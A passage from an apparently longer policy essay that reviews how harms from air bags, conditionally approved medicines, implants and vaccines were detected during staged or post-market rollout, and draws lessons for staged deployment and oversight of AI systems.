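NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations programme found the cause by studying individual crashes. The agency's *Special Crash Investigations* recounts that the team confirmed its first air bag death in 1991 and then had to find others. The team looked for deaths in minor or moderate crashes and recorded the change in speed, belt use, any braking before impact and the part of the car that caused the injury. Deaths at such low speeds are rare without an air bag, so even a few cases were informative.

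The victims had all been in the path of the inflating bag or its cover. Some were already sitting there, such as infants in rear-facing seats and short drivers close to the wheel. Others moved there just before the crash. Of 183 children killed by passenger air bags, 115 were unbelted or wrongly belted and were thrown forward when the car braked before the crash.

NHTSA recognized the danger more slowly than the method suggests. Of the five children killed by passenger air bags in 1994, it began investigating two deaths that December and the other three between August 1995 and April 1996. Two of the five investigations began at least 16 months after the death. Meanwhile, the number of vehicles with passenger air bags grew by millions a year. By mid-November 1996, NHTSA knew that passenger air bags had killed 31 children and that driver air bags had killed 19 drivers in minor or moderate crashes.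 It later counted 33 such driver deaths from crashes before the end of that year.

NHTSA acted in steps. In 1995 it let makers install air bag off switches in vehicles where a child seat would not fit in the back, and in November 1996 it ordered clearer warning labels. A coalition of carmakers, insurers and safety groups urged parents to put children in the back seat. NHTSA made a larger change in March 1997, when it allowed a gentler test on a sled so that makers could reduce the force of the bags. The earlier test required an air bag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man when the car hit a barrier, which encouraged makers to build powerful bags. The redesigned bags had 13% to 16% lower peak pressure, and the pressure built up 24% to 30% more slowly. In May 2000, NHTSA adopted the rule requiring advanced air bags, with tests that represent infants, young children and small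 women.

The rate of child deaths from passenger air bags fell from 0.23 per million vehicles per year in model year 1997 to 0.07 in model year 1998, the first year of the redesign. Families were also moving children to the back seat, but this can explain only a small part of the difference, because cars built a year apart were on the road during mostly the same years. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from air bags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later.

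By the final count, at the start of 2009, air bags had killed 296 people: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved about 28,000 lives by then.

The deaths count as *found late* because the phase-in ended before the first death, and no later rule limited the installation of passenger air bags while investigators worked. A 1991 law required them in all new cars from September 1997, and makers were already installing them faster than that. About 42 million vehicles had the original passenger air bags before the redesign. Nobody could roll these back, and children were still dying in such vehicles ten years later.

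If a gate had stopped makers from fitting passenger air bags after the first 1994 cases came to light, until the redesign was ready, it might have saved up to 70 children who died in vehicles from model years 1996 and 1997. It would also have left nearly 24 million vehicles without a device that, across all model years, had saved about 5,100 passengers by 2009 and killed fewer than 200. Letting makers expand with weaker bags would have been better than a complete halt, and makers could probably have supplied those bags sooner if regulators had changed the test sooner.

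### Takata's inflators

Even a careful three-year trial would not have revealed the fault in air bags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier. Their inflators used ammonium nitrate to produce gas. Over years, heat and moisture damaged this propellant until it could burn too quickly and burst the metal case, firing fragments at the people in the car. Ruptures killed more than two dozen people in the United States, and recalls there covered about 67 million inflators.

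This latent damage generally took more than five years to become dangerous, even in hot and humid places, whereas the phase-ins above reached every new vehicle within three years. Some inflators had manufacturing errors and ruptured sooner, which obscured the wider problem. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars because Takata blamed a mistake at its factory.

No phase-in applied to these inflators, so a longer one would not have helped. Takata began selling them around 2000, when every new car already had to have air bags, and a new propellant did not count as a new feature. Tests that artificially aged the inflators could have given earlier warning, but only if someone reported the results honestly. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

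### Measuring a feature's effect

While a feature is spreading, vehicles with and without it share the same roads. Analysts can use this natural experiment to estimate the feature's effect by comparing the two groups' crash records, even when the effect is too small to see in any single crash.

NHTSA's evaluation of stability control worked in this way. Analysts compared models that had recently gained the system with earlier versions of the same models. They could not simply count crashes, because one group might have driven more miles. They therefore also counted crashes that stability control should not affect, such as those in which another vehicle hit a car that was standing still. If *S* is the number of single-vehicle crashes and *C* the number of these comparison crashes, the reduction is:

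1 − (*S*₁/*C*₁) / (*S*₀/*C*₀)

Here 1 marks vehicles with the system and 0 marks those without it. Suppose the older cars had 1,000 single-vehicle crashes and 1,000 comparison crashes, and the newer ones had 330 and 500. The ratio of single-vehicle to comparison crashes is 1 for the older cars and 0.66 for the newer ones, so the reduction is 34%.

According to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*, stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34% in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. NHTSA estimated that it could prevent 71% of car rollovers and 84% of sport utility vehicle rollovers in such crashes. Drivers were not randomly assigned the system, so changes in who bought each model, or in the model itself, could have influenced the results, but those changes probably don't fully explain effects this large.

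Before the phase-in began, regulators already had good evidence that stability control worked. Manufacturers had been fitting it voluntarily, and this natural experiment supported the decision to require it. The rule's projected benefits came from raising the share of new light vehicles with the system from 71% to 100%. NHTSA expected this to prevent between 1,547 and 2,534 deaths a year once every vehicle on the road had it.

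Field data can also correct an optimistic forecast. In 1984, NHTSA expected air bags alone to reduce deaths by 20% to 40%. It later found a reduction of 11% for drivers across all crashes. The gap is large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because many of the later drivers also wore belts.

### What carries over to AI

A slower phase-in of a vehicle safety standard leaves more people without protection, while a slower release of a risky AI model exposes fewer people to it. Permits for driverless cars are a closer parallel to staged AI deployment because they restrict the vehicles themselves.

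Phase-ins are a better model for rules about AI safeguards. Suppose a law required AI agents to ask for confirmation before they deleted files. Developers could first give the safeguard to a random 10% of users and compare their file losses with everyone else's. Random assignment would make this comparison more reliable than NHTSA's. The trial might also reveal an unintended effect, such as users approving every request without reading it. A developer could then correct the safeguard much faster than carmakers could replace old air bags, unless the model had open weights.

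The air bag investigators also had advantages that AI regulators would have to create. Police and hospitals had already recorded the deaths, the wrecked cars were physical evidence, and the investigators did not work for the carmakers. An equivalent team for AI would need a legal right to see usage logs and a way to learn about injuries that happen outside the developer's own systems. Even with these advantages, NHTSA took more than a year to begin investigating some of the children's deaths, so a deployment stage of only a few weeks would probably have been too short.

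## Conditional approval of medicines

Before a new medicine goes on sale, researchers normally test it on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands. Since 1992, US regulators have also allowed some medicines to be sold before trials have shown that they help patients, on condition that the company supplies the evidence later. Both practices have long records, so we can compare widening access after the evidence is available with widening it before.

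### Trial phases as stages

The typical figures below come from *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The last column applies the rule of three to side effects that nobody had in a trial of 100, 300 or 3,000 people.

| Phase | People | Length | Drugs that move on | Rate a clean record could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | 1 in 33 |
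| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | 1 in 1,000 |

Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 23 reach phase 3 and about six get past it. Many of the others don't work or cost too much to develop, so the number that drop out isn't the number of unsafe drugs the trials caught.

A company cannot begin phase 1 until the FDA has had 30 days to review its animal studies, manufacturing and trial plans. It must then report serious side effects as they occur, and the FDA can stop a trial at any time by imposing a *clinical hold*. Each phase also has close monitoring and a limit on who receives the drug. The main difference from staged deployment is that the people exposed are volunteers in a study rather than ordinary patients.

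### How approval on incomplete evidence works

The US version of conditional approval is called accelerated approval. It has four steps:

1. A company tests a drug for a serious disease that lacks good treatments. It measures a *surrogate endpoint*, such as whether tumours shrink, because this takes less time than measuring whether patients live longer or feel better.
2. The FDA approves the drug if it judges that the effect on the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.
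3. The company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the permission to a regular approval. If the trial fails, or the company does not carry it out, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

The European Union has had a similar procedure since 2006, called conditional marketing authorisation. Regulators must conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, and that making the drug available immediately is worth the remaining uncertainty. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it.

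Regulators have seldom let a conditional authorisation end, although it expires each year unless they renew it, which should make it easier to remove a drug. Of the first 30 medicines given conditional authorisation, up to mid-2016, 11 had moved to a standard authorisation and regulators had revoked none. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, received conditional authorisation in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm that it worked, but the European Commission did not refuse renewal until March 2025.

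The US Congress strengthened accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. Congress also shortened the procedure for withdrawing drugs, and an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now do so more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024).

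Neither the American nor the European procedure caps the number of patients, so neither is staged deployment. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) examined 90 uses of cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received the drugs for these uses while the evidence was incomplete. That is nearly 2,000 patients per use in Medicare alone.

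The evidence missing at conditional approval is also mainly about benefit, whereas a staged release of an AI system would look mainly for harm. Benefit and harm are hard to separate in medicine, since a toxic drug with no benefit only does harm. The early trials tend to be small and often have no control group, which makes them poor at detecting uncommon side effects.

### What the confirmatory trials found

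Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public FDA data to follow cancer drugs approved from 2013 onwards. They counted each combination of a drug and a disease separately. For 46 of these combinations, more than five years had passed since approval:

| Result after more than five years | Number of 46 |
|---|---|
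| Trials showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 |
| Trials did not show either | 19 |
| No results yet | 7 |

The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so it converted at least nine without proof that they helped patients live longer or better. Ten of the 46 had left the market.

Many of the conversions relied on another surrogate. Liu and colleagues found that, of all 48 conversions among drugs approved between 2013 and 2023, only 19 were based on longer survival, while 21 were based on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and seven on tumour response. One drug received regular approval although its confirmatory trial was negative. A drug can be useful without extending life, for instance by delaying painful symptoms, but the later evidence in these cases did not show whether the drug helped patients, which was the question the FDA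 had postponed.

Ineffective drugs left the market after 3.6 years, down from 9.9. Some of this improvement may be an illusion, because any slow withdrawals among the most recently approved drugs would not have happened yet. Over the same period, the time to convert to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

Part of the delay in confirming a drug's benefit comes from the deadlines themselves. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. The FDA had allowed companies a median of 49 months to finish the confirmatory trials. By the end of 2020, 16 of the drugs still lacked regular approval, and companies had not completed the trials for nine of them.

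*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs. Drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.15 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that a drug doesn't help, though some trials are slow for reasons unrelated to the drug's benefit, such as the rarity of the disease.

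Even a clear negative result may not end sales quickly. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found almost the same rate of premature birth with the drug as with a placebo. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it and obtained a hearing. Makena stayed on sale until April 2023, 12 years after approval and more than three years after the trial was published.

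### The Elevidys gene therapy

Most conditional approvals make a drug available to all its intended patients at once. Elevidys, a gene therapy made by the US company Sarepta Therapeutics, is closer to staged deployment because the FDA first approved it for a narrow age group. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle, mostly in boys, and often kills them in their twenties or thirties. A modified virus delivers a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin, a protein their muscles need. Patients receive a single, irreversible infusion.

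In June 2023, the FDA granted accelerated approval for children aged 4 and 5. A trial had shown that their bodies produced the shortened protein, but not that they moved any better. Acute liver injury was already among the common side effects, and the FDA advised weekly liver tests for three months after treatment. BioPharma Dive reported that Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's gene therapy office, had overruled other reviewers to approve the drug.

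In the confirmatory trial, 63 boys aged 4 to 7 received Elevidys and 62 received a placebo. After a year, the treated boys scored on average 0.65 points better than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in four if the treatment did nothing (p = 0.24). The treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as getting up from the floor, which they did 0.64 seconds faster.

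In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks accepted that the trial had missed its main goal but called the other results compelling. In June 2024 he overruled his staff again. The drug received regular approval for patients aged 4 or over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not, in both cases excluding patients with certain mutations. The company's trials had included only eight patients who could not walk. Marks and his staff disagreed about whether the drug worked, not about its safety.

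About 800 people had received Elevidys by January 2025, according to *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*. In March, Sarepta announced the first death linked to the treatment. The patient was a 16-year-old who could not walk, and his liver failed about nine weeks after the infusion. In June, Sarepta reported that a second boy who could not walk had died of liver failure, and it stopped shipping the drug for such patients.

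A third patient, an adult with a different muscle disease, died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. On 18 July, the FDA put Sarepta's trials for that disease on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, but three days later it announced that it would pause shipments from 22 July, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request* (2025) recounts.

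In November, the FDA (2025) ended its approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk and added its most prominent safety warning to the drug's label. It also ordered Sarepta to monitor the livers of 200 patients for at least a year after treatment. Elevidys remains approved for patients aged 4 and over who can walk.

The liver deaths were *found late* by the standard used for the other cases, because they came to light after access had widened. Doctors and the company recognised the first death quickly, but the response was slower. For about three months after announcing that death, Sarepta kept supplying the drug for patients who could not walk.

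The FDA's two actions on 18 July show how much a regulator's position changes once a product is on sale. The agency could order a halt to the trials, but it began by asking Sarepta to stop selling Elevidys voluntarily. It can also suspend a licence when there is a danger to health, though doing so for an approved treatment is a much larger step than pausing a trial. The death in the trial is closer to an example of catching a failure early, because the trial's monitoring recorded the liver failure and the hold stopped further exposure. However, the two Elevidys deaths also contributed to the decision to impose the hold.

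### Could the first approval have revealed the risk?

Treating more 4- and 5-year-olds would probably not have revealed how dangerous Elevidys was for older patients. Its dose rises with body weight up to 70 kg (Singer and Wang, 2024, *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*). The boys in the confirmatory trial weighed 22 kg on average, so a 70 kg teenager would receive about 3.2 times as much virus in total. *Adeno-Associated Virus Toxicity in Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* identifies dose as the most important influence on toxicity.

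Weight may not be the whole explanation, because the dose per kilogram was the same. Patients who can't walk are usually at a later stage of the disease and have more medical problems, and *From molecular correction to functional rescue* describes them as more vulnerable to fatal liver failure. Whichever factor mattered more, young children who could walk were a poor sample of later patients.

The younger group could show the kind of harm to look for. *Safety profile of Duchenne muscular dystrophy gene therapy*, by Popovich, Kuzenkova and colleagues, describes 22 patients at a Moscow hospital that offered the treatment to 4- and 5-year-olds. Two had acute liver injury six to eight weeks after the infusion, and both needed high doses of steroids. These children received Elevidys after the US expansion, so their cases could not have influenced that decision. But the FDA already knew about liver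 injury from earlier trials. It lacked evidence of how severe the injury would be in older and heavier patients.

Eight patients were too few to provide that evidence. Even if the treatment had killed 1 in 20 of those who could not walk, the chance of seeing a death among eight would have been only 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). If the risk were 1 in 50, a stage would need about 150 patients for a 95% chance of at least one death, and three would die on average.

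Severe liver injury would be a better warning sign because it is more common. If it affected 1 patient in 11, as in Moscow, a stage of about 33 patients would have a 95% chance of including a case. Doctors could then compare its severity with that of the cases in younger children before treating anyone else. Capping the second stage this way might have led to stronger precautions before the deaths, although the FDA could not have used a few severe cases to predict precisely how many patients would die.

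Sarepta is now running a trial of roughly this size. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), a patient organisation, describes a study of about 25 patients who cannot walk and who also receive sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expects to finish enrolment by the end of 2026 and to have 12-week results in early 2027. Twelve weeks should cover the period in which the fatal cases appeared. But even if all 25 patients survive, the true death rate could be as high as 11%, so the liver tests will be more informative than the absence of deaths.

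### Early access and weak enforcement

The case for conditional approval is that some patients cannot wait. Imatinib, which greatly improved survival in one form of leukaemia, reached patients sooner through accelerated approval. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to the 90 cancer treatments they studied gave Medicare patients 76,164 more years of life, an average of about five months each. About 80% of the patients received drugs for uses to which the FDA later gave regular approval. These estimates extrapolate from one insurer's records and assume that older patients in ordinary care gained as much as trial participants.

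Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the years gained, and more than half the patients received drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. At the time of approval, nobody could reliably tell the best three drugs from the ineffective ones. Capping every drug at a few hundred patients would have protected people from the ineffective drugs, but it would also have withheld the best three from most of the patients they helped.

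Duchenne patients who wait for a treatment can lose abilities that no drug will restore. Three years after treatment, children who received Elevidys had declined at least 70% more slowly than a control group, according to the Institut de Myologie's *Increasing efficacy of Elevidys in DMD*. This is encouraging, but the comparison is weaker than the original trial's. The placebo group had by then received the drug too, so Sarepta had to use untreated patients from outside the trial as controls.

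Critics mostly accept that early access can be worthwhile, but object that regulators do not enforce its conditions. Liu told RAPS (2024), an association for regulatory professionals, that confirmatory trials often finish long after approval and still leave doubt about whether a drug works and for whom. Until the trials finish, patients and insurers pay for drugs whose benefit is uncertain. Naci and colleagues put the additional cost to Medicare at $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. For breast cancer drugs, the figure was $4.5 million per year of life gained.

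The 2022 reform answers part of this criticism by requiring earlier trials and making withdrawal easier, but it cannot make a regulator use its powers. The Elevidys case suggests that the evidence required at a given stage can be less decisive than the rules imply. In 2023 the FDA said that the confirmatory trial might lead it to revise or withdraw the approval. When the trial missed its main goal, the agency instead extended access to older patients.

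### When a gate opens before the evidence is in

Late evidence delays a company's sales before a drug is approved, but after conditional approval the company can keep selling, and the regulator can stop it only by withdrawing a product that patients and doctors already use. An AI law that allowed general access in exchange for a promise of later studies would give developers the same weak incentive to finish them on time. Ending access on a fixed date unless the developer supplies the evidence would strengthen that incentive, but Translarna's ten years of renewals show that such a deadline works only if regulators are willing to let the permission end.

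Open access can also make the evidence harder to collect. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, which is one reason to start the trial before approval. Similarly, if every school could use an AI tutor, researchers would struggle to find similar schools without it. They could recruit and measure a comparison group during a limited stage of deployment, while most schools were still waiting for access.

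AI would also need much shorter deadlines for confirmatory studies than medicines do. If regulators gave developers the 49 months that the FDA typically allowed for confirmatory trials, companies would have replaced most models before the results arrived. A study of a retired model could still inform decisions about its successors, but it would come too late to protect the people who had used it.

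The Elevidys case is a reason to also specify which patients the evidence must cover. If a medical AI system had worked well for young adults with one illness, a regulator could let it advise a limited number of elderly patients with several illnesses, then check those cases before allowing wider use.

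## How soon harms were found once medicines and implants were in use

*Post-market surveillance* is the collection and analysis of harm reports and usage data after a product goes on sale. A staged release depends on the same methods to find harms before the next stage begins. Medicine has used these methods for decades, so its records show how long it usually takes to find harms.

### How surveillance works

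The simplest method is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator that they suspect a product caused an injury. Analysts then look for injuries that make up an unusually large share of one product's reports. For example, if 20 of the 400 reports about a new drug (5%) mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs (1%), the fivefold difference is a reason to investigate.

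This comparison can be made without knowing how many people took the drug, but that also means it can't show how common the injury is. Reports are also an uneven sample. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* lists several known distortions: many reactions go unreported, people report serious reactions more often than mild ones, and they report more once a drug becomes notorious.

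A *registry* supplies the missing number by recording everyone who receives a certain kind of product, such as a hip implant, and what happens to them afterwards. In active monitoring, analysts search insurance claims or hospital records for an injury and compare users of a product with similar people who did not use it. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* recounts that US government auditors criticised the FDA for relying heavily on companies to report safety problems. The US Congress then required the agency to carry out active monitoring independently of the companies.

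A few spontaneous reports can reveal an injury that appears soon after use and is very rare in people who haven't used the product. Detecting injuries that are also common among non-users requires a comparison group, and detecting those that develop slowly requires years of follow-up.

### Safety actions on new drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known count of safety problems found after drugs were approved. It covers all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, made up of 183 conventional medicines and 39 biologics (products such as antibodies that come from living cells). It counts three kinds of event up to February 2017: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications.

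The 123 safety events affected 32% of the drugs. Three were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, 2017).

| Type of approval | Rate of safety events compared with other drugs |
|---|---|
| Psychiatric drugs | 3.8 times |
| Accelerated approval | 2.2 times |
| Biologics | 1.9 times |
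| Approval close to the FDA's review deadline | 1.9 times |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.5 times |

The last two rows suggest that decisions hurried to meet a deadline may be riskier than quick reviews, perhaps because the quickest reviews often involve drugs with unusually clear evidence. The study can't show that the deadline itself caused any harm.

The 4.2 years is the time until the FDA acted, which is longer than the time until someone first suspected a problem. It also depends on how quickly doctors started using each drug. Even so, the FDA took no such action on half of the affected drugs in their first four years on sale, when doctors could prescribe them widely. A limited stage would have fewer patients, so it would need much closer monitoring to find the same harms sooner.

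### Japan's close watch on new drugs

Japan has two schemes that try to provide this closer monitoring. Since 2001, companies have had to carry out *early post-marketing phase vigilance* for the first six months after a new drug's launch. *Questions and Answers (Qs and As) on Early Post-marketing Phase Vigilance* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), sets out the duties. Company representatives explain the scheme to each hospital, normally before delivering the drug, and regularly remind doctors to report serious reactions. The company must pass these reports to the regulator within 15 days, even if the label already lists the reaction. It must also submit a summary within two months after the six-month period ends.

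Under the other, stricter scheme, *all-case surveillance*, companies selling some drugs must collect data on every patient until they reach a target number or an agreed period ends. Regulators mostly require it for cancer drugs and for rare diseases, where few Japanese patients took part in the trials. Neither scheme limits how many people may receive the drug, so neither is staged deployment. Regulators can separately restrict a new drug to certain hospitals or doctors for a time, which is closer to staged deployment.

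Several studies have measured the results of this extra monitoring. Narukawa (2017), in *Research on the Situation and Implications of the Early Postmarketing Phase Vigilance*, surveyed drug companies about the six-month scheme. In about 15% of cases, the scheme's findings led to a change in the drug's risk plan, its label or other safety information. Narukawa could not determine whether the scheme reduced harm.

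*Postmarketing all-case surveillance trends and contribution to safety measures* (Nakao, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,871 approvals between 1999 and 2019, of which 277 required all-case surveillance. Regulators had finished re-examining 87 of these drugs. They had introduced new safety measures for 53, but had drawn on the surveillance results for only 14 of those. Most of the 14 involved small label changes, such as adding a side effect, only one involved a change to the warning section, and no drug lost its approval.

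Doctors' spontaneous reports seem to have revealed more harms than all-case surveillance did. Suzuki, Sato and Sasaki (2019), in *Does Industry-Conducted All-Case Surveillance of Newly Approved Oncology Drugs*, studied 15 cancer drugs whose all-case surveillance had ended after roughly two to six years. Most of the serious reactions added to the drugs' labels were identified through spontaneous reports rather than the surveillance summaries. Fujikawa and Ono (2017), in *Analysis of Safety-Related Regulatory Actions for New Drugs in Japan*, found a similar pattern among 338 new drugs, 119 of which had a major safety action after launch. Each additional 100 spontaneous reports of serious reactions was associated with a 4% higher rate of safety action, but neither the number of reports from company surveillance nor all-case surveillance itself made a clear difference.

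Watching every patient could still be useful despite these results. Regulators choose the drugs they worry about most for the scheme, and Fujikawa and Ono suggest that doctors may prescribe more carefully when they know they must report every case. If that prevents injuries, there will be fewer to discover. Fujikawa worked for a drug company, and drug companies bear much of the scheme's cost, but Nakao and colleagues also doubted that it was worth the cost.

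Both schemes rely on drug companies' sales representatives for much of the work, which is a weakness. Both also lack a comparison group. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* notes the same limit in 24 required Korean studies.

### Harms that the trials had already hinted at

The six-month scheme has sometimes produced quick warnings. Uzu, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs*, looked at 44 cancer drugs and at reactions that damage the bone marrow, liver, kidneys or lungs. Two of the drugs had new label warnings about one of these reactions within six months of launch.

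Cabazitaxel, a prostate cancer drug, was launched in Japan in September 2014. Within three months, doctors had reported 28 cases of severe fever with a shortage of white blood cells, and five of the patients had died. The company then added advice on preventing and treating the condition. In a small Japanese trial before approval, 24 of 44 patients (55%) had developed the same condition, compared with 7.5% in a larger trial abroad. The original label gave only the foreign figure.

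The other drug was abemaciclib, for breast cancer. By May 2019, six months after launch, there had been 14 serious cases of lung inflammation and three deaths. Again, the company already had a sign of the risk, since 13.2% of the Japanese patients in its trial had developed lung inflammation, compared with 2.7% of all patients. For both drugs, a better decision at approval could have prevented some of the harm without further monitoring.

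Gefitinib, a lung cancer drug sold as Iressa, shows the same problem on a larger scale. Japan was the first country to approve it, on 5 July 2002, and the six-month scheme applied to it. On 15 October, at the ministry's request, doctors received an urgent letter about lung inflammation. By then, 26 patients had developed the inflammation and 13 of them had died, according to *Past Issues*, from a Japanese group that campaigns on drug injuries.

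The warning letter came quickly, but there was no limit on how many patients could receive Iressa. BioCentury's *Iressa & pneumonia* (2002) reported 81 deaths by early December, when about 18,000 people in Japan had taken the drug. MHLW's *Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Safety Information No. 212* (2005) records that the ministry had received reports of 1,473 cases and 588 deaths by the end of 2004. Some of these deaths probably happened before the letter but were reported after it.

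The same bulletin shows that rates based on spontaneous reports can be unreliable. The manufacturer, AstraZeneca, estimated that 86,800 patients had taken gefitinib by then, so about 1.7% had a reported lung injury. Another estimate for the same month was about 44,000 patients, which would make the rate 3.3%. When the company followed 3,322 patients directly in 2003, 5.8% developed a lung injury and 2.3% died of one. Depending on the estimate, doctors may therefore have reported between about 30% and 60% of cases, even though the drug was constantly in the news.

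AstraZeneca argued that the warnings had worked. Hama reports in *Iressa should have never been approved* that, according to the company, the share of reported cases ending in death fell from 48% at first to 31% after the October letter. Earlier treatment could explain the fall, but publicity could also have prompted doctors to report milder cases.

A small first stage could easily have exposed this danger. By the rule of three, at a death rate of 2.3%, a stage of about 130 patients would have a 95% chance of including at least one death. About 50 patients would give the same chance of including at least one lung injury. *Emerging ethnic differences in lung cancer therapy* reports that 2% of the Japanese patients in the trials before approval developed severe lung disease, while no patients elsewhere did. Getting someone to act on a case was therefore harder than finding one. A stage would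 have helped mainly if its rules had required a decision, for instance by stopping new prescriptions after the second severe lung injury until experts had reviewed both cases.

Japan was later stricter with erlotinib, a similar drug approved in 2007, and required all-case surveillance from the start. The plan was to follow 3,000 patients, but the company eventually analysed 9,909.

### Natalizumab's suspension and return

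Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping certain immune cells out of the brain. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004, based on one-year results from two-year trials. In February 2005, its makers learned that two trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. The makers suspended sales on 28 February, three months after launch.

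Two cases were enough because PML is extremely rare in people with multiple sclerosis who don't take such drugs. But the harm took much longer than three months to detect. After those two cases, investigators re-examined the death of a man who had taken natalizumab in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and found that he had had PML. His doctors had diagnosed a brain tumour when he fell ill in July 2003, about 19 months before anyone connected PML with the drug.

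A review of about 3,000 trial participants found no further cases, which put the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment. If the FDA had waited for the two-year results, it would probably have learned of the infections before approving the drug. The harm therefore counts as found late, even though it was found soon after launch.

Many patients wanted the drug back because it prevented relapses so well. The FDA allowed its return in June 2006 under a mandatory programme called TOUCH. Doctors, infusion centres and patients had to enrol, staff had to check for new symptoms before each infusion, and doctors had to report regularly on each patient.

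More cases of PML occurred, and by early 2012 there had been 212 among about 100,000 patients worldwide. With counts of both cases and patients, researchers found three things that raised the risk: more than two years of treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies to the virus that causes PML. Doctors can test for the antibodies and offer high-risk patients another drug. TOUCH had no cap on patient numbers and no gate, but it shows that close monitoring can make a dangerous product safer even if it does not lead to a withdrawal.

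### Hip implants and slow failures

The ASR hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. Wear could release metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed another operation. DePuy launched the ASR in 2003. Australia's joint registry reported an unusually high rate of repeat operations in 2007, and DePuy withdrew the implant there in December 2009. It recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12% to 13% of patients needed a repeat operation within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000.

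A trial comparing the ASR with an ordinary hip could have found this with about 200 patients in each group. By the formula used for the discharge letters, that would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 5% of patients with an ordinary hip needed another operation within five years, compared with 13% of those with the ASR. But the result could have taken up to five years, and adding patients would have shortened the wait only somewhat.

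Orthopaedic surgeons have therefore developed a form of staged deployment, usually called *stepwise introduction*. After laboratory tests, a few dozen patients receive the implant. Over the first two years, specialised X-rays measure its movement in the bone to a fraction of a millimetre, because early movement can predict later loosening. If the results are good, several hospitals try the implant in larger groups of patients, and registries track its wider use. Britain set up a voluntary programme of this kind, Beyond Compliance, after the ASR recall.

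There is some evidence that this helps. In 2011, Rob Nelissen and colleagues in the Netherlands reported that knee implants tested with these X-rays had 22% to 35% fewer repeat operations in national registries than untested ones. Careful manufacturers might both test more and design better implants, so the testing may not explain the whole difference. An early measurement can replace years of waiting only if it tracks the way the product fails. The X-rays might have missed the ASR's main fault, because an implant can be firmly fixed in the bone while its surfaces wear away. Blood tests for metal would have been a more direct sign.

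### Products released to everyone

Vaccines usually reach millions of healthy people soon after approval. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in the autumn of 1998. In its trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. The difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

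By July 1999, the national reporting system had received reports of 15 cases after about 1.5 million doses. About 51 in 100,000 infants had the condition each year, so around 15 cases would occur in the week after 1.5 million doses even if the vaccine were harmless (1,500,000 × 0.00051 ÷ 52). But people report only some cases, and most of those reported had begun within a week of vaccination. Investigators checked medical records in California and Minnesota and found higher rates among recently vaccinated infants. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a halt in July, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 10,000.

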